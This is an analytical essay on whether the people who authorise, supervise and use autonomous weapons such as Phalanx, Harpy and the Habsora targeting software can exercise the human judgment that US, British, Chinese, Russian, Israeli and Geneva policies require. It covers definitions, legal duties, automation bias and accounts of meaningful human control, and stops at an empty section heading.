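# Whether operators of autonomous weapons can exercise the judgment that human-control policies assume

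## Autonomous weapons and the people who authorise, supervise and use them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons existed decades before the current wave of artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. More than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026).

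Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians, and often with a person monitoring them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that forces are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target.

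Policies on autonomous weapons commonly require a person to keep judgment or control over the use of force. That person is usually an operator, who runs or supervises the weapon, or a commander, who authorises its use and sets its limits. The requirement assumes that these people understand the weapon, rely on it to the right degree, have time to think and can stop it. How realistic these assumptions are depends a good deal on the particular weapon.

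Three kinds of system cover most of the range. The first is an air-defence system in automatic mode, such as Phalanx on a ship or a Patriot missile battery on land. The second is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The standard example is the Israeli-made Harpy, which attacks radars. The third is software that nominates targets for people to approve, such as Habsora ("the Gospel"), which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Much of the evidence on human judgment concerns software like Habsora, although it is not itself a weapon.

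### One engagement, from detection to assessment

When a warship expects a missile attack, for example, engineers and naval officers have already decided which features of a moving object mark it as a threat, long before anything appears on the ship's radar. The commander then authorises automatic mode for a specific stretch of sea and period, and an operator switches it on.

From that moment the machine can run the whole sequence alone. The radar detects an object, and the software identifies it by comparing it with the stored criteria for a threat. The software then selects that object as the one to fire at, perhaps ahead of others. The gun tracks the object and fires, and the radar assesses the result by checking whether the object is still flying. Sari describes all these steps on Phalanx, from search to "kill assessment", as running without operator input. The operator's job during the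 engagement is to watch, and to halt the gun if the object turns out to be, for example, a friendly helicopter.

A Harpy attack follows the same steps over a far larger area and a much longer time. Before launch, people program a search area and load a library of enemy air-defence radar signatures. They don't need to know where any particular radar is. The munition flies to the area and circles for up to two and a half hours, by one account that Sari cites. It compares each radar emission it detects with the library, dives on a match, and automatically aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. No one is asked to confirm the target, so nearly all the human judgment in such an attack has to come before launch.

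Habsora is used much earlier in the process. According to press reports, it cross-references telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to check that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. It then suggests targets, which human analysts review and approve or reject. *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2024) points out that outsiders do not know how the analysts decide or how often they reject a target.

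After a target is nominated in a force that follows NATO doctrine, staff check the quality of the intelligence. Formal validation establishes whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Planners rank it against other targets, and the commander approves the final list. Immediately before the attack, the people carrying it out must make a "positive identification", meaning that they establish with reasonable certainty that what they are about to attack is the approved target. This step matters because days or weeks may have passed since validation. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, staff compress these steps into one quick sequence, often within a single team.

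The points at which a person can act therefore differ sharply across the three examples.

| Point of human action | Air defence in automatic mode | Harpy-type loitering munition | Target-nomination software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers and officers define what counts as a threat | Specialists build the library of radar signatures | Developers choose the data and the patterns that flag a target |
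| Authorisation | Commander permits automatic mode for a place and period | Commander approves the mission and the search area | Commander approves attacks on particular targets |
| Activation | Operator switches the mode on | Operator launches the munition | Analyst runs the software; no force follows from this alone |
| Approval of each target | None needed | None needed | Analysts and commander accept or reject |
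| Supervision | Operator watches the engagement | Attack can proceed without it | People supervise whatever weapon they then use |
| Abort | Operator halts the firing | Automatic if the radar falls silent | People can stop at any step before they release a weapon |

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Official definitions turn mainly on whether a person picks the particular target. The fullest set is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. (These definitions may change: Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.)

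The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The system can still find and track possible targets, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target by itself. A "fire and forget" missile, which needs no guidance from the operator after launch, is semi-autonomous because an operator chose its target.

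The operator's choice has to be fairly specific. An operator may select a group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count. The Harpy is therefore autonomous, because people choose only the kind of target it attacks and the munition finds the individual targets. States negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have taken much the same position. Under their *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft of a possible agreement, a system falls within the definition of an autonomous weapon even if an operator has set the parameters of the target.

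An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can override while it runs. The directive calls for a design that lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Meeting that requirement does not show that a real operator, some hours into a watch and with a missile seconds away, would notice an error and stop the weapon in time.

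Much of the public debate uses a shorthand for these arrangements. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot attack a target until that person has selected it. The US Congressional Research Service uses the phrase as a synonym for semi-autonomous in its *Defense Primer* (2023). A person is "on the loop" when the weapon can attack alone but the person can monitor it and halt an engagement (*Defense Primer*, 2022). "Out of the loop" covers the rest. American policy on human judgment calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A commander can provide that involvement before launch, so the policy does not require a person in the loop.

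These labels describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself. The Patriot has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has picked out, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. The same crew can therefore go from being in the loop to being on it by switching modes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, use the Patriot to argue that a system's category has to depend on how it is being used in each case.

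Other weapons are also hard to classify. The United Kingdom suggested in 2018 that Phalanx, the textbook example of an autonomous weapon, can detect a target from parameters a controller has set but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. That would put its classification as autonomous in some doubt. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper that distinguishes between military uses of AI, discusses "last mile targeting", where software takes over the final part of an attack, for example because a weapon has lost contact with its operator. The American definition makes that weapon semi-autonomous if the operator had already chosen the target, but not if the software may switch to a different one.

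None of this depends on AI. The Geneva talks have mostly stayed neutral about technology, and some classifications even count landmines as autonomous weapons, as Blanchard and Bruun note. Sari would exclude mines, arguing that a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off and does not select among possible targets.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. All such systems differ from weapons in that at least one human decision comes between their output and any physical harm. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, for example to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones use machine learning to find patterns in very large amounts of data. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the usual name but are wary of the word "support", because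 it implies that the software helps, when in many cases the software seems to weaken the human role.

### Three legal duties that call for judgment

The law of armed conflict applies whatever technology is used, as the ICRC says in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. Three duties under that law matter most here.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, not civilian property or civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that they were wrong. Sensors can supply facts relevant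 to all three rules, but somebody has to judge what is "excessive" or "feasible" because a sensor cannot measure either.

The weighing is usually easy for a gun that fires at incoming missiles over open water, because a missile is a military object by its nature and any civilians at risk are mostly in passing ships or aircraft. With nominated targets the weighing can be very hard, but at least it clearly falls to the person looking at the named target on the screen.

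Loitering munitions such as the Harpy are the difficult case, and lawyers disagree about them. The ICRC, on Sari's account, holds that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch and may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine. Sari thinks the operator cannot finish verifying before launch, because the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon will hit, and nobody knows which object that will be when a Harpy takes off. The same problem arises with proportionality, since the expected harm depends on where the target is and what is around it. Sari concludes that people decide in advance which category of object is a lawful target (active enemy air-defence radars, for example), and the machine does part of the verification by establishing that a particular emitter belongs to that category.

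Sari's reasoning seems sound as a description of what happens, but it is less reassuring about who is exercising judgment. A radar's signature is good evidence that the object is a radar of a certain type, but it carries no information about who lives nearby. If the munition cannot assess that, the commander must have done so for every place in the search area where a radar might switch on during the flight. Other weapons rely on weaker evidence about the target. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided munition that Sari compares with the Harpy, recognises targets by visual features that software has learned from examples, and these may be poor proxies for the legally relevant features.

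### Why the kind of system matters for the evidence

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support software by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguards for the weapon are therefore limits set beforehand and a means of stopping it, while those for the software depend on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

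Authorising, supervising and using autonomous weapons are different mental tasks. An analyst given a nominated target has to check whether the nomination is correct. An operator supervising an air-defence system has to stay alert through long periods when nothing is wrong, and then intervene when something is. A commander who launches a loitering munition has to predict what it will encounter and how it will respond in a place the commander cannot see. A person who is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the others.

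Most recent experiments test the first task by showing participants a target and a machine's recommendation, which they accept or reject. Such studies are well suited to measuring automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. But the main negotiations do not cover this human role, even though it is the best studied. The policies are mainly about weapons that need no approval for each target. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that the international debate has long concentrated on the weapon at the end of the targeting process, and The Ploughshares Monitor adds that decision-support systems fall outside the Geneva group's remit because states do not regard them as weapons.

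Some of the findings should carry over. A Patriot operator in manual mode, deciding whether to fire at a target the system has picked out, is doing something close to what the experiments measure. Hesitation delays an attack when an analyst is reviewing a recommendation, but lets it go ahead when an operator is supervising a battery in auto-fire mode. An experiment in which participants must press a button to approve a strike therefore does not, on its own, measure how often they would press one to prevent it.

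The gap between experiments and actual use is wider for the commander of a loitering munition, who has no recommendation to accept or reject. Researchers would need to compare what commanders expected a weapon to do in a given area with what it then did, and accept-or-reject experiments do not collect that evidence.

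## What national and international policies say about human judgment

In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense commits to designing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase is central to US policy on autonomous weapons. The department adopted it in 2012 and kept it when it revised the directive in January 2023. The directive's glossary defines ordinary terms such as "operator" and "fielding", but it does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment".

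### What the American phrase requires

The phrase is part of a design requirement. Those who build a weapon must make it possible for people to exercise judgment, but the requirement does not cover how well they do so. Two other clauses cover conduct. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 revision added to the directive, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". The directive therefore requires people to use judgment, but nearly all its detail concerns the conditions for judgment rather than the judgment itself.

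The directive does not require a person to approve each target, a rule that would abolish the class of weapon it regulates. Instead, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must break off or request more input from an operator. A commander who sends a Harpy-type munition over a chosen area for two hours can therefore meet the standard entirely before launch, provided that the munition keeps to those limits and the commander understood what it was likely to do there.

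The directive counts an attack as an "unintended engagement" if it strikes people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, or if it causes more collateral damage than the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This standard varies with what commanders intend. The law sets a minimum, but beyond that the test is stricter when a commander has thought carefully about what the weapon must spare.

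### Interfaces, training, testing and senior review

The requirements for the operator's screen and controls are specific enough to check. An interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a Patriot operator could not tell whether the battery was in manual or auto-fire mode, the interface would not meet these requirements.

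An operator needs to know more than the weapon's status, however. A console can accurately show that the weapon is in automatic mode and tracking an object, yet give the operator no reason to doubt that the object is a missile. A further clause calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can see into, audit and explain. Those personnel may be engineers or investigators, and need not include the operator.

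Each military department must certify that its operators have learned enough about a system to exercise appropriate judgment. It must also keep its training and doctrine under review, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Only operators need the certificate, which seems backwards for a loitering munition, because the commander's forecast before launch matters more than anything an operator does afterwards. A certificate shows that someone completed the training, but not how often that person would catch a wrong identification.

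The directive requires testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. Testers must check the weapon again when its software changes, and the service that owns it must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more tests. The directive's definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so a test programme that left out operators would miss some kinds of failure. The directive puts an under secretary in charge of research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for a weapon's autonomy, but it gives no official the task of setting similar standards for operators, such as how many misidentified targets they may let through or how quickly they must be able to halt the weapon.

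Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the reviewers verify that the design has the capabilities people need to exercise judgment. Before fielding, they must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" that judgment. "Demonstrated" is the most demanding word the directive uses about human judgment, but the directive leaves the reviewers to decide what counts as a demonstration.

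Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The Phalanx is therefore exempt in its normal role, while a Harpy-type weapon that hunts for radars would need approval. The exemption has a reasonable basis, since the targets are objects and armed forces have decades of experience with such weapons. But it means that the senior review does not cover the engagements in which an operator has the least time to intervene. The exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's general requirements on design, interfaces, training and testing.

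The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, such as software that only nominates targets. An American analyst who reviews the nominated targets may still be subject to many other rules.

### The ordered revision and the Senate bill

Directive 3000.09 may soon change. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The order gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revision appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text stands.

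A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the forces use autonomous capabilities. This is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive expressly provides for weapons that attack without anyone selecting the individual target. The claim is defensible only if "in the loop" includes whoever switched the weapon on. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, was fairly unconcerned about another revision because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He may well be right about reliability, but a commander can use a perfectly reliable weapon without much judgment. Horowitz also thought that Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

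The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive, which has similar wording, requires the department to build weapons that allow judgment. The committee's draft would impose a heavier duty by making the department responsible for whether people exercise it.

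The draft also requires that the systems allow human supervision and have some means for a person to intervene or end an engagement. They must have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, supply their controllers with adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. A munition that flies for hours with no link to its operator seems unlikely to comply, unless the final wording allows supervision to end at launch. The only decision that the draft unconditionally reserves for people is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

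NOTUS points out that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. A weapon can have the listed features while its operator pays no attention to them. The records and a proposed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses are more promising, because investigators could compare an operator's decisions with them. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the same year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

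The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer. Its provisions will become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs. But the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the basic text of a bill that Congress normally passes every year, so they have better prospects than most proposals on the subject. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous and AI technology.

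### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain uses a different phrase to much the same effect. The Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand, so the policy is compatible with a weapon that nobody is watching. In Geneva in September 2026, Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that would build on it.

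China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. This appears stricter than the American directive, which accepts that some weapons run without supervision. But the unacceptable class is very narrow, because a weapon must combine several features to belong to it, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and the paper does not settle what happens to the many weapons that fit neither description.

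Russia accepts the principle of human control but rejects any common definition of it. Its delegate told the September meeting that control over these weapons is an important means of complying with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and thinks the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. If each state chooses its own form of control, outsiders have no common standard for judging whether a state has too little.

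Israel makes the Harpy and uses Habsora, so its view matters more than most. In comments to the Geneva group in 2020, it said human judgment will always be part of the process because people develop, test and approve a weapon and decide to use it. The same is true of other weapons, including landmines. Israel's position describes where people are involved but sets no standard for how much they must know or do.

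### The Geneva clauses

The closest thing to an international standard comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its member states asked a group of government experts to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible agreement. They left for later whether it would be binding. The group met for ten days a year over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Because it worked by consensus, a single state could keep a clause out.

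The draft of December 2025 from the CCW GGE on LAWS, as the group is officially abbreviated, shows how the clauses fit together. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. It then declares that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the weapon's use and effects lawful, and it lists measures by which states should ensure this:

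- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
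- timely deactivation, "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

Most of this concerns what people do before launch. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself when its fuel runs low would satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody could recall it. The draft does not require an operator to watch the weapon. Its limits on area and duration are meant to make the effects predictable enough for a commander to judge in advance, but whether they do depends heavily on what is inside the area.

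The draft asks that, before deployment, states carry out legal reviews, test weapons with realistic simulations, and train both operators and those in the chain of command. The training should cover the weapon's capabilities and limitations in the circumstances where they expect to use it. This requirement covers more people than the American certificate, which applies only to operators. Like the directive, the draft has no measure of whether the training worked.

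The adopted report covers the same topics in the same order, judging by the summary that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave the following week. It defines the weapons, affirms existing law and the prohibitions that follow from it, and requires control and human judgment. It then sets out measures to reduce risk, which rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects, and ends with responsibility. In den Bosch did not list the individual limits on targets, area and duration, so the adopted limits may differ from those in the December list. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript.

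In December, the text used "should" for legal reviews by states. By the afternoon of 4 September, hours before adoption, the wording was "must", according to a statement by Turkey's delegate in a United Nations transcript. Turkey listed paragraphs that used "must", and the list did not include paragraph 36, which contained the measures on human control. This suggests that those measures remained recommendations, but the evidence is weak because Turkey said its list was incomplete.

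The central phrase also changed. In the final week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to use the word "human" with both "judgment" and "control". Turkey, on the last day, and the chair, in den Bosch, a week later, both spoke of "control and human judgment". Read strictly, that wording leaves open whether the control has to be human, so a state could argue that software exercises control when it keeps a weapon inside its boundary. The Korean newsmagazine 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that phrases on human control and protection had been dropped from the text, though the reference to human judgment remained if the chair's summary is right. A United Nations transcript shows that another delegation had defended the older version of paragraph 36 during the final week, arguing that human control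 is what allows a court to establish who is legally responsible for a violation.

The definition of the weapons also changed, becoming broader in one respect. December's draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. Under paragraph 25 of the final report, the parts need only be "operating together" and able to find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without any action by the system's operator. In den Bosch stated on the record that a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the Phalanx qualifies because it could shoot down a crewed aircraft, even though navies bought it to stop missiles. As in the December draft, a weapon counts as autonomous if people choose only the class of target.

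Sari argues in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording may cover far more than weapons. In a modern network, a sensor may detect an object, an analysis program may classify it and a missile battery elsewhere may fire. The sensor and program can change from one attack to the next. If a sensor or program only has to operate together with the weapon, it might count as a component of an autonomous weapon and need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, the Geneva text could cover some software that now counts as decision support, at least where its output feeds a weapon that can then attack without further human action.

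### How states and campaigners read the text

Turkey put its understanding of the report on record hours before the group adopted it. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that the clause on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised.

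Turkey is surely right that the report does not require constant control. The December draft didn't either, and such a requirement would have ruled out the Harpy and most similar weapons. Turkey's claim that the clauses on judgment only restate existing law matters more. If that is so, a commander who complies with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions has automatically exercised enough judgment, and nobody has a separate ground for complaint under the clauses. Turkey also holds that "must" in the report reflects only the obligations each state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its own reading even the firmer wording on legal reviews adds nothing to its duties. Other states may disagree, but they knew of Turkey's reading when they adopted the report.

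The Red Cross and the campaigners favour a firmer standard, "meaningful human control", which requires human control to be substantive and not nominal. The phrase has been losing support, and the UN disarmament office (UNODA) programme for the September session includes a side event whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of their use, keep them away from places where civilians are present, and require supervision that allows a person to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Shortly before the last session, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a legally binding agreement should contain.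 The paper differs from the group's report mainly in calling for a binding agreement, whereas the report was written to suit either a binding or a non-binding outcome. The paper would also require more of the operator, since a self-destruct mechanism satisfies the December draft's clause on deactivation but does not allow anyone to supervise an attack.

Human Rights Watch was more willing to accept the proposed text. On 1 September it asked states to keep paragraph 36, including its limits on scale, target, time, space and number of engagements, and said that stronger provisions, chiefly a prohibition on systems that target people, could wait for negotiations. After the group adopted its final report, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for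 negotiating a treaty.

Another gap is that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that make the weapons, as Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg found in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (2026). This is normal for an agreement between states. But much of what an operator can know or do depends on decisions the manufacturer made years earlier, and a state that buys a finished weapon abroad may have little say in them.

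The experts had recommended that the treaty's members endorse their report and decide what should happen next. Meeting in Geneva, the members reached a compromise on 21 November and agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to the agency report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). A majority wanted a legally binding agreement. American and Russian opposition kept the conference from adopting a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the decision left open whether any future measures would be binding.

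No treaty currently requires human judgment over autonomous weapons specifically. The general law of armed conflict applies, and beyond that each state sets its own policy.

### Automation bias in the policies

Few of these policies mention automation bias, the best-documented weakness in human supervision. The American directive refers to unintended bias in the AI itself, but never to automation bias in the people using it. The December draft in Geneva calls on states to take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but names none. It also applies only to autonomous weapons, whose operators have no recommendation to approve, so the bias would mostly show as launching a weapon on trust or failing to stop it.

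The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is a non-binding statement that the United States drafted and more than fifty states have endorsed. Under it, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments that fit the context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Because the declaration covers military AI in general, this provision applies to analysts who check nominated targets as well as to commanders of autonomous weapons.

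The declaration's only remedy for automation bias is training, and it includes no test of whether the training reduced the bias. A state could give its analysts one lecture and claim to have complied. A measurable version would require, for example, that reviewers catch a stated share of wrong recommendations, but none of these governments has published such a commitment.

The table sets out what each policy asks for, who has to provide it and when.

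| Policy | What it requires | Of whom | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023, in force) | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgment; clear interfaces; realistic tests | Military departments, with senior reviewers for most new autonomous weapons | Design, testing and fielding |
| | Certified training; appropriate care in use | Operators need the certificate; operators and commanders owe the care | Before and during use |
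| US Senate committee draft (June 2026, proposed) | Personnel who exercise judgment; supervision; means of stopping the weapon; records of target selection | Department of Defense | Design, use and after incidents |
| British AI policy (2022) | Context-appropriate human involvement | Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Before use, through set limits, or during it |
| Chinese working paper (2022) | Human control and the ability to suspend the weapon at any time | States | During use |
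| Russian statement (September 2026) | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Each state | Left to the state |
| Israeli comments (2020) | No set standard; human judgment assumed to be present | People who develop, approve and use the weapon | Development to the decision to use |
| Geneva draft (December 2025, superseded) | Predictable effects; limits on targets, time, area and engagements; deactivation or self-destruction | States and those responsible for use | Mostly before launch |
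| | Training; measures against automation bias | States, for operators and the chain of command | Before deployment and throughout the weapon's life |
| Geneva experts' report (September 2026, non-binding) | Control and human judgment; effects that people can understand; legal review | States | Across the weapon's life |
| Political Declaration (2023, non-binding) | Training to understand the system and reduce automation bias | States, for those who use military AI or approve its use | Before use |

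## What a person needs in order to exercise judgment

The policies require human judgment without defining it, so nobody can yet test whether an operator or commander has exercised it. A usable definition has to connect the person's decision to the facts of the attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. If an inquiry asks why a missile hit one house and not the house beside it, and a person exercised judgment, the answer should include what that person concluded about the two houses.

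Another way to put this is to ask whether the person would have noticed and decided differently if the target had been a family home. If not, their judgment made no difference to the attack, even though they took part in it.

### Four things that resemble judgment

Officials often point to things that are easier to observe than judgment: someone was present, someone approved the attack, someone could have stopped it, or someone is legally responsible for it. Each can be true without the other three, and without anyone having exercised judgment.

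A trainee sitting beside a Phalanx operator is present at the engagement but approves nothing, cannot reach the controls and is not responsible for the result.

An analyst in another country may approve a target on the basis of a file that somebody has falsified. The approval is formally complete, but the analyst is far from the attack, cannot recall the missile and, if the forgery was good enough, has probably committed no crime. Even with honest files an approval can be empty. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. (This is the same Michael Horowitz who later worked on the American directive.)

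An engineer at a relay station may be able to stop an attack by cutting the data link to a munition that aborts when it loses contact. But the engineer is not at the scene, knows nothing about the target, has approved nothing and has no duty to monitor the attack.

Legal responsibility can also exist without control over the original act. A military superior who learns afterwards that subordinates committed a war crime, and does nothing to have them punished, can be criminally liable for that failure. This applies even if the superior was absent at the time, approved nothing and had no chance to intervene.

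### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but it is no clearer than "judgment". The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and it still has no universally accepted definition, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The most detailed philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), sets two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

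Tracking means that the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were at the target. A weapon tracks that reason if it would detect children when they are present, not detect them when they are absent, and act accordingly in both cases.

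A system can perform well in tests while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A Harpy is similarly limited because it tracks the commander's reason for attacking a radar but not the reason for sparing a family who live beside it. One remedy is to change where the machine operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with pedestrians. The military equivalent is to confine the weapon to places without civilians.

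The two conditions leave open how responsive a system must be and whose reasons it must follow. Those reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander fully understands it. On this account, a commander can therefore have meaningful human control while committing a war crime.

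Tracing means that the weapon's actions must lead back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand, or at least be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

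The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the tracing condition, even though they have no bad intentions.

They doubt that commanders can currently meet either requirement. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, what supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

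The tracing condition is weaker than the policies in one respect, though. A single designer who understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy the condition, even if no one using the weapon knew how it behaved. The American directive and the Geneva draft call for operators and commanders to understand it. A test of those policies therefore needs conditions that apply to a particular person at the time of a particular decision.

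### Four working conditions

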